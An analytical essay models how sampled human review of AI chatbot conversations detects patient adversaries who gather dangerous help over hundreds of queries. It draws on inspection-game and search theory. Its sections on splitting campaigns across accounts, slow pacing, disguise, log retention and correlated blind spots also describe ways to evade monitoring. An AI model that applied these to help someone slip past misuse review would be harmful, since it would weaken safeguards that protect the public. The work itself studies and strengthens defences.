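# How much sampled review deters a patient adversary seeking dangerous help from AI

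## What sampled review is and what a patient adversary needs

Sampled review is the practice of having people read a small share of what users ask an AI system, to find the few who want help with serious harm. The companies that run these systems rely first on software, which can scan every message, and use human reviewers for cases where software is bad at identifying intent. How much the reviewers add depends on the adversary. Software mostly handles a single, plainly worded request for help with an attack, but an adversary who collects the same help in small pieces over months gives reviewers many chances to notice, though each chance is small.

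ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count. The number of separate people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, from December 2026, notes that a 2025 OpenAI study counted log-ins and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts counted twice. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts the number of people at more than 1 billion. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives an older traffic figure of about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

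Suppose one of these users needs a few hundred answers over several months to make a dangerous project work, and the company has enough reviewers to read only a tiny part of the traffic. How likely is a reviewer to read one of the user's questions and understand its purpose in time? Is that likely enough to deter the user?

### The path of a query

The first obstacle is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests. The second is monitoring software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for what was then the company's most capable widely released model, describes two tiers of monitoring. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. A slower model trained to reason about safety policy then identifies which kind of threat the answer would serve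 and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that can also add instructions to steer the chatbot's answer away from harm without blocking it.

An AI system may answer a query and still flag it, or the whole account, for closer review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flags for possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for a more detailed review, or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the company tries to stop the user from opening new ones. If conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

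Most outcomes are milder than that. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI lists extra monitoring, a stricter blocking setting and loss of access to the relevant capabilities as steps short of a ban, and a person reviews the account only "in certain cases". Users can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Referral to outside bodies is routine in one field, child protection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

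An adversary can also be detected without a flag. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators use public sources and tips from partners as well as its own detection tools, and they work out who is behind an account where the evidence allows. A low review rate therefore sets a minimum for an adversary's total risk of exposure, but is little help in estimating how much higher the risk is.

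The timing of review matters as much as its amount. Software does the review before release, while the user waits. For some higher-risk uses of Astra, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity, and if that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a second check clears it. According to an OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, a series of risky-looking requests can also lead to temporary extra checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject. Human reviewers could not check 29,000 messages a second before release, so human review generally happens afterward.

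A reviewer who reads a query after the answer has been released cannot take the answer back. If the reviewer recognises a campaign at its 150th query out of 200, the adversary keeps 150 answers, and a ban either blocks the other 50 or delays the adversary, who must get them some other way. Review can also come too late to stop any of the campaign. With a three-week backlog, a reviewer cannot stop questions asked in the last three weeks, though discovering the campaign may still help identify the person behind it.

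### What the reviewers read

Reviewers can read a random sample of all traffic, or they can read what software has flagged. Companies describe the second method far more often. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that in this area human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. The two methods can also be combined. Under Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, flagged prompts "might be sampled for review" by software or by people, so a flag does not guarantee that a person will read the prompt.

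Cost explains the preference. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, reading a random 1% would take about 52,000 reviewers, if each message takes one minute and each reviewer works eight hours a day. If software instead flagged 90% of harmful messages and one innocent message in a thousand, it would produce about 2.5 million flags a day, and 58 reviewers could read enough of them to give the average harmful message the same 1% chance of being read.

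If reviewers read only the messages that the software flags, they never see the 10% of harmful messages it misses, however many reviewers the company hires. A careful adversary would want to exploit this gap. Random sampling is far too expensive as a way of catching people, but it can include messages that the classifier misses. Neither method covers all traffic. For certain approved business customers, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted monitoring logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

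Reviewers must also choose whether to sample queries or accounts. Suppose that an adversary sends 200 queries from one account. If reviewers draw one query in a hundred from the whole stream, they will read two of the 200 on average. They will probably see at least one, but without its context. If they instead draw one account in a hundred and read everything in it, they will still read two on average, but they have a 99% chance of reading none of the queries and a 1% chance of reading all 200 in order. Reading the full sequence would make the adversary's campaign much easier to understand than reading a few isolated queries.

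If the adversary splits the campaign across ten accounts of 20 queries each, the chance that reviewers draw at least one account rises to almost 10%, but a reviewer who draws one account sees only a tenth of the queries.

Reviewers need context because harmful intent often does not show in any one message. OpenAI notes that, in cases of possible violence, a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern. It assesses cyberattack risk across the whole campaign, since a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful. Anthropic uses software to summarize individual interactions and then check the summaries for problems that appear only in aggregate. A human reviewer is more likely to recognize harmful intent from such a summary than from a single question about laboratory equipment.

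### Why most flags point at innocent people

Reviewers who read only flagged queries still spend nearly all their time on innocent users, because harmful queries are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose that one query in a million is harmful, and that a flag catches 90% of harmful queries and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. For every million queries, the flag marks about 1,000 harmless ones and at most one harmful one, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is real.

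A second check helps a good deal, which is one reason to build monitors in tiers. Suppose a slower model reviews the flagged queries and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. About one in 13 of the remaining flags is then real. The second check also drops some harmful queries, so the two together catch 81% of them, where the first alone caught 90%. These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. If the same phrasing gets past both, or the same innocent specialist triggers both, the second adds little.

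Repeated queries also make a harmful account easier to identify. At the rates of the first check, an account that sends 200 harmful queries collects about 180 flags, while an ordinary account with as many queries will most likely collect none. This supports acting on accounts that pass a threshold, as OpenAI does, and it is also why the number of accounts an adversary uses matters so much. However, the comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because false flags are not spread evenly across users. A virologist or a security tester may set off the same classifier every working day.

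False alarms, in which a legitimate user or group is flagged as a harmful campaign, limit how aggressive the system can be. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves defence and attack, which is partly why it runs separate access programmes for vetted researchers.

### The patient adversary

A patient adversary pursues the same goal for weeks or months. They can wait, start again if they lose an account, and use what they have already learned. An impulsive adversary asks in anger or on a whim, usually in one sitting, and may stop after a refusal or a warning. AI companies have reported catching long-running misuse campaigns, so patient adversaries do exist, though the campaigns that companies catch may differ from those they miss.

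The case for sampled review depends heavily on the assumption that a patient adversary needs hundreds of answers. OpenAI worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of defence because it hypothesises that somebody building a biological or chemical weapon "would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". This is plausible because laboratory work fails in particular ways and each failure raises new questions. But it is still a hypothesis, and it may become less true as models improve, because better answers need fewer follow-ups. If one answer were enough, a reviewer who reads one query in a hundred would almost never see the question that mattered.

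Five quantities describe the contest between this adversary and the reviewers:

- The review rate, r, is the probability that a human reviewer reads a given query.
- The recognition probability, s, is the probability that a reviewer who reads a query from a harmful campaign sees it for what it is.
- The campaign length, n, is the number of queries a campaign needs that a reviewer could in principle recognise. A campaign here means all the queries that one adversary makes towards one harmful goal, over any number of accounts and any length of time.
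- The detection probability, P, is the chance that reviewers read and recognise at least one query of a campaign before the campaign is complete.
- The linkage probability, l, is the chance that recognising one query exposes the whole campaign and not just the account that sent it.

Campaign length, n, counts only the questions that a reviewer could tell from coursework. If a person asks 1,000 questions and 800 of them are indistinguishable from a student's, n is 200. Estimates of the recognition probability should be somewhat pessimistic. Reviewers make mistakes, and any campaign query that received an answer has already passed the software's block, so the harmful queries that reviewers see after release are the ones that are harder to recognize.

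How much detection sets back an adversary depends on whether the company can link their accounts. When a person uses one account in their own name, a reviewer who recognises one query exposes their identity and all their other queries. If an adversary has several accounts that the company cannot connect, the reviewer closes only one, and the adversary keeps the earlier answers and continues on another account. P can then be high while the adversary loses very little.

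Whether a given P deters an adversary depends on which of two mechanisms is at work. Deterrence by punishment works when the consequences of being caught would be too severe, and deterrence by denial works when the attempt would probably fail or take too long. An account ban alone is a weak punishment for somebody who expected to lose accounts. A police visit is a stronger one, but the company must first learn who the person is and have grounds for a referral. Denial doesn't require identifying the person, but the interruptions must be frequent enough, and waste enough time, that the help is no longer worth collecting.

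The value of that help is its uplift, which is how much using the AI system raises the adversary's chance of causing harm. An adversary with a good textbook and a skilled friend gains little from the system, so they may stop using it at the first sign of trouble and still try to cause harm.

An illustrative base case uses assumed rather than measured values of r = 1%, s = 50% and n = 200. Neither OpenAI's description of its human review of violent content nor Anthropic's description of its safeguards states the share of queries that people read. A rate of 1% would be very high for random sampling of all traffic, as the 52,000 reviewers show, but could be too low for queries that the software flags. The 50% gives reviewers an even chance of recognising a campaign query they read, and 200 represents the few hundred answers in the opening example. With these values, reviewers read two of the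 campaign's queries on average and recognise one. Some campaigns will have two or three queries recognised, and others will have none.

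## How the chance of detection builds up over a campaign

Any one query gives a campaign away with probability rs, the review rate times the recognition probability. In the base case that is half of 1%, or one chance in 200. The query slips by with probability 1 − rs. If what happens to one query has no bearing on the others, all n of them slip by with probability (1 − rs)^n, and the detection probability is whatever remains:

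P = 1 − (1 − rs)^n

With r = 1%, s = 50% and n = 200, each question has a 99.5% chance of going unnoticed, but the reviewers have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

When rs is small, 1 − rs is very nearly e^(−rs), where e is the constant 2.718 on which natural logarithms rest. That gives a simpler form:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−nrs)

The approximation gives 63.2% in the base case, and the exact figure is 63.3%. It is useful mainly because it shows that P depends only on the product nrs, the average number of queries that reviewers recognise. Doubling the chance that a reviewer recognises a dangerous query therefore raises P as much as doubling the number of reviewers. The table gives P for several values of nrs, with the campaign length that produces each one at the base-case r and s.

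| Queries recognised on average (nrs) | Campaign length (n) | Detection probability (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 39% |
| 1 | 200 | 63% |
| 2 | 400 | 86% |
| 3 | 600 | 95% |
| 4.6 | 920 | 99% |

The chance of detection, P, reaches 95% at 598 queries by the exact formula. The company would need to review almost 3% of queries, about three times the base rate, to have the same chance of detecting a campaign of 200. At the low end of the table, P rises roughly in proportion to the amount of review, but at the high end each further percentage point requires more review. P depends heavily on the assumed values. For example, at a review rate of 0.1%, P for a campaign of 200 queries is below 10%.

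This arithmetic is standard in inspection work. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for checking plant shipments, uses the same formula, with an allowance for inspectors who look at an infested plant and miss the pest. Its tables also give 598 as the sample size needed for 95% confidence when 1% of plants carry the pest and inspectors notice half of the infested plants they examine. In a campaign, the 1% is the share of queries reviewed and the 598 is the number of queries sent, but the chances multiply in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency also measures its sampling by the chance of finding at least one defective item. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it calculates that chance assuming there are enough defective items to yield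 a significant quantity of nuclear material. The number of defective items in that calculation corresponds to the length of a campaign.

A fixed review rate is much more likely to catch a long campaign than a short one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks each item in a dataset with 10% probability. The auditor will check at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. These are the chances of detection only if the auditor recognizes every bad item they check.

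### When in the campaign detection comes

P does not measure how early in a campaign detection happens. If reviewers read queries as soon as they arrive, they will have found half of all base-case campaigns by the 139th query. They find the campaigns they detect at the 84th query on average.

These figures assume that the first query is as easy to recognise as the last, but recognition probably improves as the purpose of the questions becomes clear. If s climbs steadily from zero to 100% over the campaign, its average is still 50% and P is still about 63%, but the average discovery now comes at the 120th query, when the adversary already has well over half of the answers.

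Experiments with software monitors suggest that recognising misuse and recognising it in time are separate skills. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on records of AI agents at work, including harmful tasks that a user had divided into innocent-looking steps. Given a record of one of these divided tasks and a harmless record, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But every monitor did poorly on the divided tasks when it got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An earlier flag may rest on no real evidence, and a later one can't stop the task. Human reviewers may time their judgements better, but an s measured on complete conversations would probably overstate how much they recognise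 in time to act.

### Splitting the campaign over accounts

Suppose the adversary spreads 200 queries evenly over 20 accounts. If reviewers sample queries independently, each account escapes detection with probability (1 − rs)^10, so all 20 escape with probability ((1 − rs)^10)^20 = (1 − rs)^200. P is therefore 63% whether the adversary uses one account, 20, or 200.

What changes is how much the adversary loses. With 20 accounts of ten queries each, any given account has about a 5% chance of discovery, so the adversary loses one account on average and carries on with the others. A recognised query exposes the other accounts only with the linkage probability, l. The chance that at least one query does so is

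1 − (1 − rsl)^n

The chance of exposing the whole campaign is about 9.5% if l is 10%, and 39% if l is 50%. These numbers matter more than the 63% to an adversary with plenty of accounts.

The formula treats each recognised query as an independent chance to find the other accounts, which may overstate the chance of full exposure. If the company can connect the accounts in only one campaign in ten, the chance of full exposure is a tenth of 63%, or about 6%, and reading more queries cannot raise it above 10%.

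Linking a campaign's accounts can be much easier once several are known. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated groups of accounts that jointly collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. Given 30% of a group's accounts, a monitor that compared the content of queries recovered between 96% and 100% of the group. The test conditions favored the monitor, because it was given the group's size and its thresholds came from the test data. Reviewers would also rarely find 30% of the accounts by sampling alone. In the example of 20 accounts, 30% is six, and reviewers sampling at the base-case rate would find six or more in fewer than one campaign in a thousand. Payment, network and device records would have to supply most of the early links.

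### Reading whole accounts

The calculation is different if reviewers draw accounts and read everything in them. Let q be the share of accounts they read, A the number of accounts in the campaign, and s(m) the chance that a reviewer recognises the campaign from m of its queries seen together. Each account holds n/A queries, so

P = 1 − (1 − q·s(n/A))^A

If q = 2% and n = 200, an adversary who uses one account faces a P of about 2%, because a reviewer who opens the account will almost certainly understand what the adversary is doing. Splitting the queries evenly across 20 accounts raises P about ninefold, to 18%, if ten queries give a reviewer an even chance of understanding, so that s(10) = 50%. But if ten queries reveal so little that s(10) is only 2%, splitting lowers P to less than 1%.

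The break-even point is close to s(10) = 5%, because for small q, P is roughly q times A times s(n/A). Cutting a campaign into 20 pieces therefore helps the adversary only if each piece is less than a twentieth as recognisable as the whole.

If accounts are about equally busy, reading 2% of accounts takes as much work as reading 2% of queries. At that rate, query sampling would find the base-case campaign 87% of the time, while account sampling would find a single-account campaign 2% of the time. Account sampling does better only if a reviewer would recognise fewer than about one in 200 of the campaign's queries in isolation. Plant inspectors face the same problem when pests gather in a few boxes. The IPPC warns that such clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation, though the effect is small in most shipments. A campaign run entirely from one account is an extreme case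 of clustering.

The best available evidence on how much easier misuse is to detect when queries are seen together comes from cybersecurity. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents difficult hacking exercises and had a language model monitor the transcripts one at a time. The monitor caught nearly every attempt when all the steps of an exercise were in one transcript, but only about 20% when the steps were spread across separate accounts. If those proportions held for human reviewers who open a small share of accounts, splitting would cut P to about a fifth of its single-account value. The two kinds of attack also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

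Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar transcripts from different accounts and judges them together. It caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though this advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. A reviewer who reads such a group is in the same position as one who reads a single account. Statistical tests that search for these groups over many weeks have separate problems with false alarms.

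### Pacing

If r is constant, 200 queries face the same 63% chance of detection whether the adversary sends them over one week or two years, so patience by itself gains the adversary nothing. Patience matters only when other things change over time, and not all of these changes favour the adversary.

A review team with fixed capacity reads a smaller share of queries as traffic grows. Traffic probably will grow, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time. If traffic doubles at a steady pace during a campaign and the team still reads the same number of queries a day, the review rate r falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detection P drops from 63% to 50%.

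Slowing a campaign down weakens rate-based alarms more directly. At a 90% flag rate, a 200-query campaign sets off about 180 flags, which is about 90 a week over two weeks but only four or five a week over forty. A threshold low enough to catch the slow version would also catch many innocent specialists. Some alarms instead use recent weeks as the baseline for normal traffic, and a campaign that grows slowly can become part of that baseline. In Khilar's simulations, this sharply reduced the detection rate of every detector, two of them almost to zero. Setting the threshold once, from old data, leads to more false alarms because ordinary use drifts. Such thresholds gave false alarms in 12% of weeks, although they were designed to do so in 1%.

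Keeping logs for only a short time has much the same effect as splitting a campaign across accounts. If an adversary spreads 200 queries over a year and the company deletes logs after a month, a reviewer who opens the account sees about 17 queries. The reviewer's ability to understand the pattern then depends on s(17) rather than s(200), as if the campaign had been split across twelve accounts.

Keeping queries for a long time helps catch slow adversaries, because the company can recheck old queries with better classifiers. Suppose that halfway through the campaign it draws a new 1% sample from the first 100 queries, and that better tools have raised recognition to 80%. By itself, this second look has a 55% chance of finding the campaign. Multiplying its chance of failure by that of ordinary review gives the chance that both miss. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) uses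 this method for search-and-rescue planning. In its example, two searches of the same area have chances of 60% and 70%, so both fail 12% of the time and at least one succeeds 88% of the time. Here, the second look raises P from 63% to 84%, but it would come too late to keep answers from an adversary who finished within a week.

A slow campaign also gets less protection from a review backlog. If reviewers are three weeks behind, a campaign of ten queries a week for 20 weeks keeps only its last 30 queries from being reviewed before it ends, and the chance of detection, P, is 57%.

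### Disguise

An adversary who makes queries look more innocent lowers s. This may also raise n, because questions that hide their purpose may get less useful answers, so the adversary has to ask more of them. P depends on n and s through their product, ns, which is 100 in the base case. If disguise cuts recognition from 50% to 25% but doubles the number of queries to 400, ns and P are unchanged. If it cuts recognition to 10% and raises the number of queries only to 300, ns falls to 30 and P to 26%. A poor disguise can increase the chance of detection. If it cuts recognition only to 40% and triples the number of queries to 600, ns rises to 240 and P to 91%.

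Nobody knows how many extra queries disguise would require in a dangerous project. Khilar measured something similar for the copying of models, by training a small model on 3,000 answers from each simulated campaign and testing it on mathematics problems. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. If improvement grew in proportion to the number of answers, a hidden campaign would need at least 2.4 times as many queries to match an undisguised one, and disguise would help only if it reduced s by more than that factor. Somebody who needs a handful of correct answers rather than a large body of training data may need far fewer extra queries.

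### When reviewers make the same mistake every time

The formula's weakest assumption, which has a long history, is that each query has an independent chance of being detected. In *Target Detection*, Koopman (1956) treated a visual searcher's separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. Disease surveillance starts from similarly convenient assumptions: that the test is perfect and that all individuals are equally likely to be infected and to be tested. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, all of these are usually invalid.

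P barely changes when the recognition probability s varies between the queries of one campaign. If s is 90% for half of the queries and 10% for the other half, P is still 63%. Variation between campaigns lowers the average P more. If s is 90% for every query in half of the campaigns and 10% for every query in the other half, the average s is still 50%, but the average P falls to 51%.

In the extreme case, suppose that half of all disguises fool every reviewer every time and the other half fool nobody. Reviewers detect 87% of the campaigns with a useless disguise and none of the others, so P averages about 43%. It can't exceed 50% at any review rate. Doubling the review rate to 2% raises P from 43% to 49%, whereas it would raise P from 63% to 87% if misses were independent.

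If reviewers read only what software flags, they cannot detect a campaign that software never flags, however much they read. Search planners face the same limit. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a search's chance of success as the chance that the missing object is in the search area multiplied by the chance of detecting it if it is there. If there is a 25% chance that a lifeboat is outside the search area, repeated flights over that area cannot raise the chance of success above 75%.

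As review repeatedly fails to catch campaigns, those left are increasingly the ones that are hard to catch. Huang (2026) explains this effect in *The Retry Tax* with AI agents that retry tasks. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance, two attempts complete 59% of them, against 75% if every task had a 50% chance. After one failed attempt, nine in ten of the unfinished tasks are the hard ones. Similarly, in the always-or-never example, 88% of the base-case campaigns that get through all 200 queries have a disguise that works every time, so more reading of the same kind is mostly wasted.

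Less extreme mixtures put no ceiling on P, but it rises slowly. When every attempt has the same chance of success, the probability that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. It can shrink much more slowly, as a power of that number, when the chance varies from case to case. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this for AI models that try a problem many times. If recognition probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across campaigns, P in the base case would be 57%, not much lower than the simple formula gives. But an average P of 95% would take campaigns of about 2,000 queries, compared with 598 under the simple formula.

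AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine language models on one panel. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A company that screens queries with one of its own models and summarises accounts with another should therefore expect some campaigns to get past both. Human reviewers with the same training and written guidance may well share blind spots too, though we can't estimate how large these are from a panel of AI judges.

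Using different kinds of reviewer raises the chance of detection more than adding reviewers of the same kind. In the earlier example, where each disguise either always or never works, the company could split its reading equally between two kinds of reviewer. If half of all disguises fool each kind, and the two halves are independent, only a quarter fool both, so the ceiling on P rises from 50% to 75%. With the total review rate still at 1%, P rises from 43% to 53%, a larger gain than the company would get by doubling the number of identical reviewers.

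## Inspection games: what review rate makes a campaign not worth trying

A 63% chance of detection would put off some adversaries and not others, depending on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that a completed campaign is worth G to the adversary, that being caught costs L, and that the attempt costs C in time and money whatever happens. On average the attempt is then worth

(1 − P)G − PL − C

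and an adversary who reasons this way stays away when the total is below zero. That happens when P is greater than (G − C)/(G + L), or G/(G + L) if the attempt costs nothing. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that is tempted to break an arms-control treaty. His paper belongs to the theory of inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited inspections faces someone who may break a rule. The field grew out of the arms-control problems of the 1960s, according to a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games* (1995).

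The table converts the threshold into review rates for a campaign of 200 queries, with s = 50% and C = 0.

| Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed (P) | Review rate needed (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times G | 1% | 0.01% |
| 9 times G | 10% | 0.1% |
| Equal to G | 50% | 0.7% |
| One ninth of G | 90% | 2.3% |
| One ninety-ninth of G | 99% | 4.6% |

The last row takes about 450 times as much reading as the first. At the base-case rate of 1%, the company deters anyone who would lose at least 58% as much as they hope to gain. Shorter campaigns are much harder to deter. If L equals G, deterring a campaign of 20 queries requires a review rate of 6.8%, and deterring a single query requires reviewing everything.

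The company does not know G or L, and the adversary does not know P. Deterrence depends on the adversary's guess at P, which may be far too high or far too low.

### Bans, arrests and ideologues

An adversary who can open another account loses little from an account ban alone, and so falls near the bottom of the table. If L is zero, the threshold is 1 − C/G, and review deters only by denial. If C is a fifth of G, P must be above 80%, which requires a review rate of at least 1.6%. If the adversary also lost as much from being caught as it would gain from success, a P of 40% and a review rate of 0.5% would be enough.

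For somebody with many accounts, the risk of a larger loss, such as arrest, depends on the chance that the whole campaign is exposed. In the base case with a linkage probability of 10%, that chance is 9.5%, so the loss would have to be 9.5 times the gain to deter them, compared with 58% of the gain before.

A determined ideologue may not count prison as a loss, but may still care about losing the chance to carry out the attack. Suppose they have a 10% chance of success without AI and a 20% chance with it, and that detection leads to an arrest that ends the plan. Using the AI system gives them the 20% chance only if they escape detection, so they do better without it when P is above 50%. If the system would raise their chance from 1% to 20%, P must be above 95%, which takes a review rate of almost 3%. The people who would get the most uplift are therefore the hardest to deter. If detection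 leads only to a ban, they lose nothing they had before, and the company can rely only on denial.

No feasible inspection can deter some adversaries. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives an example with one inspection for two periods, in which the inspector can make the alarm as sensitive as they like. With a penalty of 10, some alarm setting deters a violator who would gain 4 or 6, but none deters a violator who would gain 12. One inspection covers only half of the time, so even a perfect one can't deter a violator whose gain is larger than the penalty.

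### Why heavier penalties may not reduce violations

The threshold assumes that the company fixes its review rate and the adversary responds to it. The outcome changes if the company can also respond to the adversary. Suppose the company loses 1 unit by reading a possible campaign, reading always reveals a real one, and stopping a real one prevents a loss of 1,000 units. If the company expects no campaigns, it has no reason to read anything. But if it reads nothing, the adversary will try a campaign. The company then has a reason to read, which makes the adversary stop.

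The game's only equilibrium is mixed, which means that each side acts at random and neither can do better by changing its odds. The company reads with probability G/(G + L), so the adversary expects to do equally well by trying or staying away. The adversary tries with probability 1 in 1,000, so the company's expected saving from reading equals the cost of reading.

Now suppose the penalty rises from L = G to L = 9G. The company cuts its reading from 50% to 10%, because that is now enough to balance the adversary's expected gains and losses. The adversary still tries one time in 1,000, since that figure depends only on the company's costs and savings.

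Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion about police and criminals, and argued that it holds under a wide range of conditions. His *Penalty and Crime* (1993) found the same in two more models, though it also discusses rival models that lead to different conclusions. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), which applies the game to tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the players' payoffs depend on each other.

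Avenhaus's example of ticket checks on public transport, where the inspector keeps the fine, shows how much the payoffs matter. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.20 per check, the inspector checks 5% of passengers and 2% evade. Doubling the fine halves both figures. An AI company collects no fines, so its position is closer to the one Tsebelis describes, but only if it keeps adjusting how much it reads to the number of campaigns it expects.

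### Announcing the rule in advance

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, let the inspector announce a randomised inspection rule in advance. The other player has already promised to obey, so can't openly threaten to break that promise in response. The inspector's commitment removes the odd result. If the company announces that it will catch slightly more than half of all campaigns, and keeps to it, an adversary with L = G does better by staying away. The company reads about as much as before, but the chance of a campaign falls from 1 in 1,000 to zero. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because with L = 9G, catching slightly more than 10% is enough.

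The hard part is keeping to the promised review rate, because when deterrence works, the reviewers find nothing, and a manager who looks only at the cases they catch will want to cut the team. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, supposes that the inspector uses a roulette wheel or similar device to decide when to inspect, with a probability others can verify. AI review has no obvious equivalent yet, and to create one, a company would first have to publish its review rate.

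Publishing a review rate could also do harm if the rate is too low. An adversary who had feared a 1% rate, and a 63% chance of detection, might be encouraged to learn that the true rate was 0.1% and the chance of detection below 10%. Committing to a rate helps only if it is high enough to deter the adversaries the company most wants to stop.

### Dresher's game

An inspector with a fixed number of inspections must also decide when to use them. Dresher studied this problem at RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), where the inspector could examine only a set number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In the standard version, the inspector has m inspections to spread over T periods. The other player may break the rule once and sees each inspection as it happens.

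The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for a violation that succeeds and 0 if the other player obeys throughout. The violator's score is the reverse. In the first period there are four possibilities:

| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector holds back | 0 | −1 |

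The inspector's payoffs in the left-hand column, where the violator waits, depend on the second period. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the violator can act safely, so the inspector gets −1. If the inspector has held back, a second-period inspection is certain, so the violator obeys and the inspector gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. The inspector's average score is −p against a violator who waits and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, against one who acts at once. The violator will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two equal. Setting −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the violator acts in the first period with probability 1/3.

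If both play this way, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine, a violation succeeds four times in nine, and the violator never acts in the other four. The inspector usually saves the inspection because it is mainly useful as a threat, and once it has been used, the violator can act without being caught.

### Stealing in small pieces

The violator in Dresher's game acts once, but a campaign consists of many small steps. Von Stengel allows up to k violations, at most one in each period, and their rewards can differ. His example is stealing nuclear material piece by piece, where the most valuable theft may be the one that brings the total to the amount needed for a bomb.

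In this game, an inspection always detects a violation committed in the same period, and detection ends the game. The violator keeps the rewards of earlier successes. The inspector never learns about a violation committed in a period without an inspection. If the inspector catches a violation with reward g, the penalty is b × g, proportional to what the violator was trying to gain.

Von Stengel solves the game by working backwards. Let V(T, m, k) be the inspector's average score with T periods, m inspections and k possible violations left, and let g be the reward for the next violation. Each period is then a small game like the one above, in which most outcomes lead to a shorter game:

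| | Violator obeys | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | V(T − 1, m − 1, k) | b × g |
| Inspector holds back | V(T − 1, m, k) | V(T − 1, m, k − 1) − g |

The calculation starts from two cases. If there are enough inspections left to cover every remaining period, the violator obeys and the score is 0. If there are no inspections left, the violator collects all the remaining rewards.

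The inspector's best probability of inspecting depends on T, m and b, but not on k or any of the rewards. With two periods and one inspection, for example, the inspector scores −pg against a violator who waits and pbg − (1 − p)g against one who acts. Every term contains g, so setting the two scores equal cancels it and gives p = 1/(2 + b). With b = 1 this is Dresher's 1/3. For longer games the probability is W(T − 1, m − 1)/W(T, m), where W(T, m) is the sum, for i from 0 to m, of b^(m − i) times the number of ways to choose i periods out of T.

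An inspector who doesn't know how much material is already missing can therefore do as well as one who does. This would be useful to an AI company, which can't know how many dangerous answers an adversary has collected. But von Stengel proves that the result requires proportional penalties. If the prison sentence were the same after the first stolen piece as after the last, the result would no longer hold, and the inspector would benefit from knowing how much had been stolen.

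A ban fits better and corresponds to b = 0, where being caught ends the game with no further penalty. The inspector should then choose the m inspection periods at random, with every combination equally likely. Suppose there are ten inspections over 100 periods, and the violator needs 20 successes, of which only the last is worth anything. Von Stengel's formula gives the violator a 9.5% chance of reaching 20. Independent sampling at a rate of 10% would give 12.2%, so fixing the number of inspections makes only a small difference. The value of partial success matters much more. If every success has the same value, a violator who keeps trying can expect about eight before being caught.

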